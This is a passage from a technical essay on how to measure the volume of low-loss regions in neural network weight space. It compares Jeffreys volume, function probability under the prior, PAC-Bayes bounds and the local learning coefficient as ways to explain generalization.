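Suppose now that the Fisher matrix is positive definite, either because the network has no redundant weights or because we have removed them. A minimum is regular if both its Hessian and its Fisher matrix are positive definite. The quadratic approximation gives the Lebesgue volume of the region where the loss is within c of its minimum. If √det F barely changes over that region, multiplying by its value at the minimum gives the Jeffreys volume:

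Jeffreys volume ≈ √det F · ω_d·(2c)^(d/2) / √det H = ω_d·(2c)^(d/2) · √(det F / det H)

If H = F, the determinants cancel and leave ω_d·(2c)^(d/2), which depends on the cutoff and the number of weights but not on the minimum. A sharp minimum has a small Lebesgue volume, but its predictions change quickly with the weights, so it contains as many distinguishable networks as a flat one. For the one-weight network and c = 0.02, the formula gives 2·√0.04 = 0.4 at every slope, which matches the earlier result.

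The logarithm of the surviving factor √(det F / det H) is the negative of the fourth term in Balasubramanian's formula. That term measures flatness relative to the Fisher matrix and is zero whenever H and F are equal. Balasubramanian suggests that it could also help to choose between solutions within one family when data are scarce, but it can only do so where H and F differ.

How often the Hessian H equals the Fisher matrix F depends on the loss. The Hessian of a log loss is the Fisher matrix on the same inputs plus a term that multiplies the network's prediction errors by the second derivatives of its outputs. This term disappears if the network fits the data perfectly. With squared error, a perfect fit can occur at finite weights, and then H = F. Sun and Nielsen prove the same equality for classifiers that assign probability one to every correct label. Softmax outputs reach probability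 one only in the limit of infinitely large weights, where both matrices shrink to zero, so no regular minimum satisfies the condition exactly.

The Hessian of the loss and the Fisher matrix can differ when the fit is imperfect. Suppose a model predicts two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, with unit Gaussian noise. Its predictions lie on a circle of radius one, and the Fisher information is 1 at every θ. If the target is a point at distance R from the centre, the curvature of the loss at the best θ is R. Compared with a target on the circle, a target at distance 4 gives half the Jeffreys volume, and a target at distance 0.25 gives twice as much. The remaining differences in flatness in this example reflect where the target lies relative to the predictions the model can make.

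For neighbourhoods defined by KL divergence, as in Scherlis and Belrose's local volume, the cancellation holds even when the network fits the data poorly. The Hessian of the KL divergence at the anchor is always the Fisher matrix, so every regular anchor has the same Jeffreys volume in the quadratic approximation. A poisoned network and a normal one of the same architecture could differ only through higher-order effects or through the number of redundant directions that we removed. In the second case, the volumes have different dimensions, so comparing them is like comparing a length with an area. This is expected because Balasubramanian built the measure by giving every ellipsoid of indistinguishable parameter settings the same weight.

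### A measure that favours no function

The volume hypothesis requires some functions to take up more space than others. Sun and Nielsen describe the Jeffreys prior as non-informative because it does not favour any network model over another. This helps when comparing families of models without prejudice, but it removes the differences in volume that would explain generalization under the volume hypothesis.

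Suppose a classifier with ten classes can fit its training images while labelling ten new images in any of the 10^10 possible ways, and each way has the same Jeffreys volume. A network drawn at random in proportion to this volume would label one of the ten new images correctly on average, which is no better than guessing. A real architecture may give some labellings more volume than others, because they allow a wider range of distinguishable probabilities. But any such preference comes from the range of predictions the network can make, not from the number of weight settings that produce each prediction.

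Natural gradient descent corresponds to Jeffreys volume, just as plain gradient descent corresponds to Lebesgue volume. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix before each step. In the one-weight network with target slope s, it changes the slope at a rate proportional to −(w − s), whether we store w or u = w². With plain gradient descent, the rate depends on which one we store.

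With very small steps and a regular Fisher matrix, natural gradient descent follows the same path through functions in any coordinates. If the parameterization helps networks generalize, an optimizer that doesn't depend on it loses that benefit. Most networks are trained with SGD or Adam, so the match between natural gradient descent and Jeffreys volume has little bearing on them.

### Dependence on the inputs

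The Fisher matrix averages over inputs, so changing the inputs can change the volume. In the one-weight network with Gaussian predictions, doubling every input doubles all Jeffreys volumes and leaves their ratios alone. Other models can change their ranking. Take a logistic regression with one weight β and one observation with input x, which predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·x)). The Fisher length of two ranges of weights is:

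| Input | Length of β from 0 to 1 | Length of β from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The first range is longer when the input is 1, and the second is longer when the input is 0.5. The weights and architecture are the same in both rows.

Dowty shows that the total volume can even jump when an input changes slightly. Suppose we have one observation with input 1 and add a second. If the second input is exactly 0, the total length stays at π, because the model always gives the new observation a probability of one half. If the second input is 0.001, the length is nearly 2π. The new observation's prediction then changes noticeably only at very large weights, where the first prediction is already almost 0 or 1, so it adds a second stretch of distinguishable models.

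The Fisher matrix F depends on the data, so for an image classifier the analyst must decide whether to compute it on training images, new images or all possible images. If a pixel is always blank in the training set, the weights attached to it have zero Fisher information there, but they may matter on other images. Switching to Lebesgue volume or prior mass doesn't avoid this problem, because low-loss regions and the KL neighbourhoods used by Scherlis and Belrose also depend on data.

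Defenders of Fisher volume can accept its dependence on inputs, since whether two networks are distinguishable depends on the inputs we give them. They also value its invariance under reparameterization. *Spherical Minimum Description Length* calls the Fisher matrix a natural metric for this reason, while acknowledging that many metrics are possible on a family of distributions. However, as Kristiadi and colleagues argued, invariance alone does not distinguish the Fisher matrix from other metrics.

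Dowty cites a stronger argument, Chentsov's theorem, which concerns changes to the data instead of the weights. In particular, the data can be replaced by a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses no information about the model's parameters. The Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under these changes.

The theorem answers the objection that the choice of metric is arbitrary if we want distance to depend only on the predicted distributions. Someone testing the volume hypothesis has reason to reject that condition, because the hypothesis is about how many weight settings produce each function.

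## The case for the probability of the function

The probability of a function is the total prior mass of all the weights that implement it. It therefore reflects how many weight settings produce the function, which Jeffreys volume does not.

### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map M, which takes each weight setting θ to the function that the network computes with those weights. If P̃ is the prior on the weights, the probability of a function f is

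P(f) = P̃(M⁻¹(f))

where M⁻¹(f) is the set of all weights that implement f. The resulting distribution over functions is the pushforward of the prior. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) calls P(f) the a-priori probability, because it is the chance that a freshly initialized network computes f before any training.

The two-weight network y = w1·w2·x has slope s = w1·w2. If both weights are standard Gaussians, the slope has density K₀(|s|)/π, where K₀ is a Bessel function that falls roughly exponentially. The probability is 0.054 for slopes from 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.0045 for slopes from 2.8 to 3.2, a ratio of 12.

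The probability of a function is finite even when its valley is infinite. Each weight setting implements exactly one function, so the probabilities of all functions add up to one, and the slope-1 band has probability 0.054 despite its infinite area. The function probability is also the same at weight settings related by rescaling the layers, because rescaling preserves the function and so maps the set M⁻¹(f) onto itself. The star domains around (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) had different prior masses, 0.026 and 0.0087, but both anchors have the same function probability because they both implement slope 1.

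Like any prior mass, a function's probability is the same in all coordinates if the prior is transformed with them. The change of coordinates doesn't have to be one-to-one, as long as the new weights, converted back to the old ones, follow the original prior. Weight normalization, which sets w = s·v/‖v‖, is an example. For a hidden unit with 784 inputs, we can draw v from a standard Gaussian and s from the distribution of lengths of such vectors, which are close to 28. Then w has its original Gaussian prior, and every function keeps its probability. If we draw s from a standard Gaussian instead, most weight vectors have a length of around 1, so w has a different prior.

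### Dependence on the architecture and the prior

Invariance under relabelling doesn't extend to the architecture. Straight lines through the origin can be written with one weight, two weights or three, and a standard Gaussian on each weight gives different probabilities to the same lines:

| Network | Slopes 0.8 to 1.2 | Slopes 2.8 to 3.2 | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = w·x | 0.097 | 0.0019 | 52 |
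| y = w1·w2·x | 0.054 | 0.0045 | 12 |
| y = w1·w2·w3·x | 0.035 | 0.0036 | 10 |

A product of weights is small whenever one of them is small, so extra layers also make flat lines more probable. The probability of a slope within 0.2 of zero is 0.16 with one weight and 0.35 with two. Changing the scale of the prior also changes the ratio of 12 in the two-weight network, which falls to 2.5 if each weight has standard deviation 2 and rises to about 5,000 if each has standard deviation 0.5.

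*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) attributes such differences to redundancy. Suppose each function has a description in bits that ends with a marker. If we store 1,000 random bits and ignore everything after the first marker, a function with a 20-bit description has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, because the other 980 bits can be anything. If we instead choose uniformly among all valid descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, with no extra bits after the marker, every description is equally likely, however short it is. Both schemes describe the same functions and are uniform over their own parameters.

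Defenders of function probability can reply that this dependence is intended, because under the volume hypothesis the architecture produces good solutions. The reply is fair, but a function then has a probability only relative to a particular architecture and prior.

### How much the probabilities vary

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated function probabilities by drawing 10^10 random weight settings for a small network and counting how often each function came up. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the overall pattern of frequencies.

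The functions' probabilities followed Zipf's law, with the rth most common function having probability 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. If the law holds at every rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and half of all random networks compute one of the roughly 10^19 most common functions. But 10^10 draws can directly reveal only about ten orders of magnitude, so most of that range is extrapolated from the fit.

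The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that a compression program can shorten by finding repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. They expected this from a general bound on maps with many more inputs than outputs:

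P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The map must be simple and must not produce mainly random-looking outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound proves only that any bias must follow this form, not that a map is biased.

*A brief note on simplicity bias* raises a further problem. An upper bound on the probability of each complex function doesn't make a simple outcome likely, because complex functions exponentially outnumber simple ones. A perceptron with seven binary inputs (0 or 1) and no bias term shows this. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise, so it always outputs 0 if all seven weights are negative. With Gaussian weights this has probability 1/128, compared with 2^−128 for a function chosen uniformly at random.

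But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) cites a proof that every possible number of 1s among the perceptron's outputs is equally likely. The probability of exactly 64 ones is therefore also 1/128, but it is divided among many different functions. The constant function is much more likely than a typical one of these, though a random perceptron is rarely constant. Training data can make the bias matter more, because they rule out most functions, and the simple functions that remain start with a much higher probability than the complex ones.

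### A bound from the probability of fitting the labels

PAC-Bayes theory turns a prior over functions into a guarantee about error on new data. Let U be the set of functions that give the correct label to all m training examples. Its prior probability P(U), the marginal likelihood, is the chance that random weights fit the training set. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the following bound for yes-or-no classification:

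−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the average error, on new data, of functions drawn from the prior restricted to U. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05. If the prior gave every labelling the same probability, P(U) would be 2^−10,000, or about 10^−3,010, and the bound would be 0.50, which is no better than guessing. A prior that favors the true labelling gives a smaller bound.

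No one can estimate such small probabilities by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide network with independent random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution, called a Gaussian process. They approximated P(U) from this distribution. For ten images of handwritten digits, where counting is still possible, the Gaussian process agreed closely with a network that had 784 units in each of its two hidden layers. They then tested the bound on 10,000 images from each of three data sets, with the ten classes merged into two:

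| Network and data | Error on new images | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR10 | 0.320 | 0.485 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR10 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

If δ was 0.05, the first bound corresponds to a P(U) of about 10^−620, which is about 2,390 orders of magnitude larger than under the prior that treats all labellings equally. The bound guarantees almost nothing on CIFAR10, but it ranks the data sets in the right order and, like the true error, rises when some training labels are replaced with random ones.

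Applying the bound to real training also assumes that the network can fit the labels perfectly, that the Gaussian process is a good approximation at finite width, and that training picks functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability among those that fit. Whether SGD does this is an empirical question. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes a later version of the bound that holds with high probability for functions drawn from this Bayesian posterior, not only on average, but it still assumes that training samples from the posterior.

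The results also depend on the prior's variance. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a much larger weight variance than they measured after SGD training. When they used the measured variances, the bounds exceeded 0.5 even for uncorrupted labels. With a weight variance of one, the fully connected network's bound was higher for MNIST than for Fashion-MNIST, which is the wrong order. The numbers in the table therefore partly reflect the choice of prior, although the measured variance need not be the right one, because it also depends on the shape of the region that fits the data.

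In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that the bound still ranked these data sets correctly for ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier. A common PAC-Bayes measure computed from the trained weights gave nearly the same value for all three. Zhang and Louis point out that the function-space bound cannot reflect the choice of optimizer, and that the Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, the changes that training makes to a network's internal representations. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* agrees that a higher marginal likelihood can give a stronger guarantee, but argues that the best bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to either marginal likelihood or generalization.

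### One over the probability as a number of hypotheses

A similar bound follows from treating Guess and Check as a choice among a limited number of candidates. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a "teacher", a narrower network of the same depth, produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a random network agrees with the teacher on every input that the data can contain. Guess and Check, which draws random networks until one fits the training set, returns a network with error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples N satisfies

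N > [ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)] / ε

The proof treats the random networks as a list that exists before anyone collects the data:

1. With high probability, a copy of the teacher appears within the first few multiples of 1/p entries.
2. That copy fits any training set, so Guess and Check stops there at the latest. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p networks.
3. A network with error above ε fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than exp(−ε·N).
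4. The chance that any bad network on the list fits the data is therefore at most about exp(−ε·N)/p. This becomes small once N is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

Consider a version of our image classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, one output and no biases. Suppose each weight takes one of four values, including zero, and the teacher has only 10 hidden units. To copy the teacher, the network needs the correct values for the 7,840 weights into ten hidden units and for the 100 weights out of the hidden layer, 90 of which are zero. The other 70,560 weights can take any value because they feed hidden units that don't affect the output. The probability p is therefore at least 4^−7,940, while any single setting of all 78,500 weights has probability 4^−78,500. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 110,000 examples. The standard bound, which counts every possible network, requires about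 1.1 million.

The same result gives a provable version of the volume hypothesis. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, the fraction with error above ε shrinks exponentially as N grows past ln(1/p)/ε. The proof requires a narrow teacher, and nobody knows whether one exists for real data. For ResNet-50 with 25% error on ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that the teacher could have only about 5% of the network's width. They acknowledge that they cannot check whether such a teacher exists, since ordinary training might fail to find it.

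In *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Berchenko (2024) proves a similar result for logical formulas built from AND and OR gates, and explains that building an object through uniformly random steps does not make every object equally likely. If the shortest formula for a function of n variables has L gates, a large random formula computes that function with probability at least ¼·(8n)^(−L). Simple functions are therefore likely enough for Guess and Check to find them before it finds a bad formula that fits the data by chance. With a million black-and-white training images of 784 pixels, the proof guarantees that the formula it finds agrees with the true function on more than 60% of new images if that function needs fewer than about 58,000 gates.

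### Volume as a consequence of simplicity

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity bias, so the two should not be treated as competing explanations. The parameter-function map assigns more of weight space to simple functions. If a simple function produced the data, that function fits the training set and has a large volume, so the networks that generalize well occupy a large volume.

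An example shows why volume has been called "tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Two problems can share every training example and differ on all later ones. Each region has the same volume in both problems, but different regions generalize well. If we instead define good solutions as the ones that a random draw usually finds, they have a large volume by definition. Simplicity bias avoids this difficulty because the distribution over functions is defined before there are any data.

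This is a good reason to measure the probabilities of functions, but simplicity bias does not explain generalization by itself either. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a bias toward simple functions helps only if simple functions describe the data, and probably hurts when the data are closer to random. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw this in their small network, whose error on new inputs rose with the complexity of the target function.

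Simplicity also depends on the choice of language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this choice is part of the inductive bias, and that bounds of this kind are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the prior. Explaining generalization by simplicity therefore requires the same assumption about data that Pakman and colleagues object to in the volume hypothesis.

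### What counts as the same function

A function's probability also depends on which inputs are compared. Valle Pérez and colleagues used all 128 inputs for the small network, 1,000 images for a larger one, and ten images to check the Gaussian process by counting. Buzaglo and colleagues require agreement on every input that the data distribution can produce. Adding inputs can split one function into several, so it can lower a function's probability but never raise it. The least demanding requirement is to fit the training labels, so P(U) includes networks that disagree on new images. A large P(U) therefore does not mean that any one of their functions is common.

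The probability of a function also depends on the choice of outputs. If the two-weight network outputs only the sign of y, slopes 1 and 3 give the same function, which has probability 0.5. If it outputs the exact value of y, each slope has probability zero because the weights are continuous. Berchenko therefore adds a tolerance when the outputs are continuous, and notes that classification does not need one.

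The size of the tolerance hardly affects the comparison between slopes 1 and 3, but its form does. If we accept slopes within a fixed distance of the target, slope 1 is 12.1 times as probable as slope 3 for very small tolerances and 14 times as probable for a tolerance of 0.8. If we instead accept slopes within 20% of the target, slope 3 gets a range three times as wide, and the ratio falls to 3.8. Scherlis and Belrose's KL cutoff corresponds to a fixed distance in this example.

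A similar choice arises for classifiers with continuous weights, because a random network almost never has exactly the same decision boundary as the teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues handle this by assuming a margin, a minimum angle between the training examples and the teacher's boundaries, so that small errors in the weights don't change any training label. A wider margin makes agreement more likely and reduces the number of examples needed. The margin they measured on Gaussian data was close to the limits of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for weights with a finite set of values.

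## Whether the scaling exponent removes the need to choose a measure

Lebesgue volume, prior mass and Jeffreys volume all give the size of a region at a fixed loss cutoff. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, instead describes how fast the region shrinks as the cutoff falls. If that rate is the same under every reasonable measure, we don't need to choose one.

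### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum w* and a ball around it that contains no point with lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. Halving a small cutoff adds about λ bits to the description of the region. If the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the quadratic approximation applies and λ is half the number of weights. Flat directions lower λ. For example, the loss w1² + w2² has λ = 1 at the origin, and w1²·w2⁴ has λ = 1/4.

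In the two-weight network, a cutoff of ε allows slopes within δ = √(2ε) of the target. In a square of side 2 centered at (1, 1), the band for slope 1 has an area of about 2.77δ. This area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

If the target slope is 0, the loss is ½·w1²·w2², and the perfect solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, the region includes a strip of area δ where w1 is below δ. Beyond the strip, w2 must stay below δ/w1, which adds an area of δ·ln(1/δ). The four quarters together give

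V(ε) = 4δ·(1 + ln(1/δ))

so λ is again 1/2, but m = 2.

To compute λ and m in general, we find coordinates u in which the loss near the minimum is a product of powers, u1^(2k1)·u2^(2k2)·…, and the Jacobian determinant is proportional to u1^h1·u2^h2·…. By a theorem from algebraic geometry, such coordinates exist if the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it at one point. For slope 0, the original weights already have this form, with k1 = k2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 0, so both coordinates give 1/2. For slope 1, we can use w1·w2 − 1 and ln w1, and the loss depends only on the first.

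The table shows the areas for three targets, using a square of side 2 centred on (0, 0), (1, 1) and (√3, √3):

| Cutoff ε | Slope 0 | Slope 1 | Slope 3 | Slope 0 / slope 1 | Slope 1 / slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.09 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.393 | 0.0555 | 0.0365 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.000002 | 0.0577 | 0.00555 | 0.00365 | 10.4 | 1.5 |

Slope 0 has a higher multiplicity, so its area keeps growing relative to the areas of slopes 1 and 3 as the cutoff falls. Slopes 1 and 3 have the same λ and m, so the ratio of their areas stays at 1.5.

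### Why a change of measure leaves the exponent alone

Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m don't change under a smooth change of coordinates whose inverse is also smooth.

1. Near the minimum, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant stays between two positive constants, c1 and c2.
2. The new volume therefore lies between c1·V(ε) and c2·V(ε) at every cutoff.
3. Multiplying V by a bounded factor can change c, but it can't change how V depends on ε in the limit.

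The proof also covers rescaling the layers of a ReLU network, but Lau and colleagues stress that the volume at any given cutoff can still change. The same steps work for a density that is smooth and positive at the minimum, so uniform volume and Gaussian prior mass have the same λ and m. In function space, the prior mass of all weights within the tolerance shrinks as the tolerance decreases, at a rate set by the most degenerate weights that implement the function. This again gives λ = 1/2 for slopes 0, 1 and 3.

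However, the relative size of the slope-1 and slope-3 regions still depends on the measure. In the squares used for the table, the slope-1 region is about 12 times as large as the slope-3 region under a standard Gaussian and 1.5 times as large under uniform volume. Both ratios hold at every small cutoff. The exponent is always 1/2, so it can't rank these regions, which it could do only if their degeneracy differed.

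The invariance also fails if a change of coordinates is not smooth in both directions at the minimum. If we store u1 = w1² and u2 = w2² for positive weights, the loss for slope 0 becomes ½·u1·u2. The area in the new coordinates is 2ε·(1 + ln(1/(2ε))), so λ doubles to 1. No positive c1 exists because the Jacobian determinant of the squaring map vanishes at zero. Around (1, 1), squaring is smooth in both directions, so λ stays at 1/2.

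Lau and colleagues give an example that depends on this. A model has one weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = w⁸·f1(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f2(x)

where f1 is a simple function, such as the identity, and f2 is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. To keep the other function's share below 1%, w can be anywhere below 0.56 for the lookup table, but must be above 0.9987 for the simple function. If we store t = w⁸ instead, both have λ = 1/2 and each gets 1% of the interval.

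They use the example to argue that a low λ means a function is easy for a particular model to implement, not that it is simple in itself. They accept a critic's point that a bias toward low λ would not by itself explain why networks favor simple functions. They also consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of blending two ready-made ones. But the example shows that the exponent depends on the parameterization, even though smooth changes of coordinates leave it unchanged.

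### The Jeffreys exception

Jeffreys volume can have a different exponent from uniform volume because its density, √det F, is zero wherever the Fisher matrix is singular. Consider the network y = w²·x with unit Gaussian noise and a target slope of 0. The loss is ½·w⁴, so the region within the cutoff has length 2·(2ε)^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The Fisher information is 4w², so the Jeffreys density is 2|w|. Integrating it over the region gives 2·(2ε)^(1/2), and the exponent rises to 1/2. The uniform measure gives a smaller exponent because squaring maps a relatively wide interval of weights to slopes near 0. Jeffreys volume measures the range of slopes, so it removes this effect.

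In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe proves that if a model with d parameters contains the true distribution, every positive prior gives λ ≤ d/2. The Jeffreys prior gives λ ≥ d/2, with m = 1 if λ = d/2. He also proves that for networks with one hidden layer, the Jeffreys prior gives exactly λ = d/2, even if the Fisher matrix is singular at the true weights.

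Suppose a network of this kind has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units with biases and 10 outputs, and the true function needs only 10 hidden units. There are 79,500 parameters, so the Jeffreys prior gives λ = 39,750. Watanabe's bound for positive priors is

λ ≤ ½·(10·795 + 90·10) = 4,425

For predictions averaged over the Bayesian posterior, the expected error on new data falls roughly as λ/N, where N is the number of training examples. The Jeffreys prior would therefore make the error at least about nine times as large. Watanabe concludes that this prior is useful for choosing between models but not for generalization.

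His theorems assume a smooth model with a normalizable Jeffreys prior, so the Fisher matrix must be nonsingular somewhere. In the networks he studies, it is singular only at weights whose function a smaller network could compute. The two-weight network and our ReLU classifier have zero Jeffreys volume at every cutoff, so they have no exponent.

### Whether the constant can be ignored

The strongest case for the exponent comes from Bayesian statistics. The negative logarithm of the posterior weight that a neighbourhood receives after N examples, before normalization, is

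N·L(w*) + λ·log N − (m − 1)·log log N + a term that stays bounded

where L is the average training loss. The constant c and the prior density affect only the bounded term. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ eventually wins, whatever the measure.

Supporters of the exponent compare this to a ball and a flat disc in three dimensions. Even the smallest ball has more volume than the widest disc, because the disc has no thickness. Computers store weights with finite precision, which in effect gives the disc a small thickness. The ball's advantage is then finite, so a constant can outweigh it, but only if it is very large.

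Constants that large arise easily in high dimensions. A 300-dimensional ball of radius 1.1, given a thickness of 10⁻⁷ in one more direction, has nearly two million times the volume of a 301-dimensional ball of radius 1. That thickness is about the precision of a standard 32-bit floating-point number near 1. Having a full extra dimension instead of that thickness multiplies the volume by about 1.4 million, but the 10% larger radius multiplies it by 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion.

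Critics also point out that the bounded term is only about a factor of log N smaller than the λ term. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes the volume by a factor of 50,000. Rescaling the layers of our image classifier by 1% changes its uniform volume by a factor of 10^334. A competing minimum would need a λ about 71 lower to offset this, or about 28 lower with a trillion examples. The classifier's λ can be as high as 39,700, so differences of this size are plausible, but we can't assume them.

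The curvatures of a real network also tend to decline gradually, with no sharp division between flat and curved directions, so the number of directions that count as flat depends on the cutoff. For this reason, Scherlis and Belrose want to know V(ε) itself over the full range of cutoffs, and to compare it across unrelated regions, such as those of networks that generalize well and badly. Even without this complication, the exponent can converge slowly. For slope 0 in the two-weight network, the measured rate of change of log V with log ε is 0.31 at a cutoff of 0.02 and 0.43 at 0.000002, compared with a limit of 0.5.

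I think the critics are right about finite cutoffs, which most practical comparisons use. The case for relying on the exponent instead of choosing a measure is strong only for Bayesian learning in the limit of abundant data.

### Why the measured slope can be n/2

The local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose measured had an exponent close to n/2, half the number of weights. For a positive density, n/2 is the largest possible learning coefficient, and published estimates for neural networks are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference may arise because the KL divergence is less degenerate than the training loss, or because their Gaussian prior cuts off the flat directions. They propose testing the second explanation by replacing the Gaussian with a quadratic term in the cost function.

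Their way of measuring volume may also contribute. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region around (1, 1) shrinks as ε^(1/2). The star domain shrinks as ε^(3/4), because a straight line leaves the curved valley sooner when the valley is narrower. If we estimate the star domain from a fixed set of random directions, none of them exactly along the valley, every radius eventually shrinks as ε^(1/2). The estimated area is proportional to the average squared radius, so it shrinks as ε^1, and the exponent 1 is n/2 for two weights.

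The Fisher matrix gives another reason to doubt that n/2 is the limiting exponent for ConvNeXt Atto. On the 1,024 images that Scherlis and Belrose used, the matrix has rank at most 9,216. If the rank is constant near the anchor, λ is half the rank, so at most 4,608, while n/2 is about 1.7 million. The basin's radius along a random direction still shrinks as ε^(1/2), because the direction almost always has some component along the few curved ones. This argument doesn't apply to Pythia, whose output assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens at each position, so the limit on the rank exceeds the number of weights.

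The star domain's exponent also depends on the coordinates. In the coordinates ln w1 and ln w2, the slope-1 valley is straight, so the star domain fills the whole band inside any ball and its exponent is 1/2 instead of 3/4. The invariance proof covers the low-loss region but not the star domain, which is the part of that region that straight lines can reach.

### How the coordinates return in estimates

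Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network at very small cutoffs. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near w* with probability density proportional to

exp(−Nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate

λ̂ = Nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If V grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss of samples drawn with weight exp(−Nβ·ε) is λ/(Nβ), so multiplying by Nβ recovers λ. In theory, β should be 1/log N. A second term in the exponent, with strength γ, replaces the ball in the definition and keeps the samples near w*, measuring distance in the stored weights. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate converges to λ under certain conditions on γ, which they leave for future work.

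The quadratic approximation shows how γ affects the result. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ · Nβ·h / (Nβ·h + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to 1/2 if Nβ·h is much larger than γ, and close to 0 if it is much smaller. Rescaling the layers changes h but not γ. With Nβ = 30 and γ = 100, the estimate for the two-weight network is 0.19 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), where the curvature is much higher. Both points have λ = 1/2. A smaller γ reduces the discrepancy, and Lau and colleagues report an experiment that verifies the invariance under rescaling. But if γ is too small, the samples can wander far from w*.

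*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets γ so that the samples cover the volume around the minimum without reaching other minima nearby. The definition of λ requires a similar choice, the radius of the ball, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes. For a target slope of 0, a ball around (1, 0) has m = 1 if its radius is below 1, and m = 2 if it is large enough to include the origin.

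The temperature also differs from the theoretical value in practice. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers often use other values of β because the sampler behaves better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses Nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, after searching for settings where the estimate barely changes with the step size. With 50,000 examples, the theoretical β = 1/log N would give Nβ of about 4,600. At Nβ = 30, a network with λ = 100 would have an average excess loss of 3.3, which is far from the limit where the cutoff goes to zero.

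Tests on real networks show how much these settings matter:

- *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports estimates for the same trained model that varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed. The logarithm of the estimate changed linearly with the logarithm of γ. It advises keeping the settings constant when comparing estimates.
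- *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines how far the samples drift. The trained model had a loss of 1.38 nats, but the samples had an average loss of 10.56. Removing the loss gradient from the sampler gave 11.59, so the samples were behaving almost like a random walk in the stored weights. With γ raised to a million and a much smaller step size, the average was 1.41.
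- *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the radius of localization as a choice of scale, and recommends measuring at several radii to find features that persist. Running the sampler for longer only checks whether the estimate at one scale is stable.

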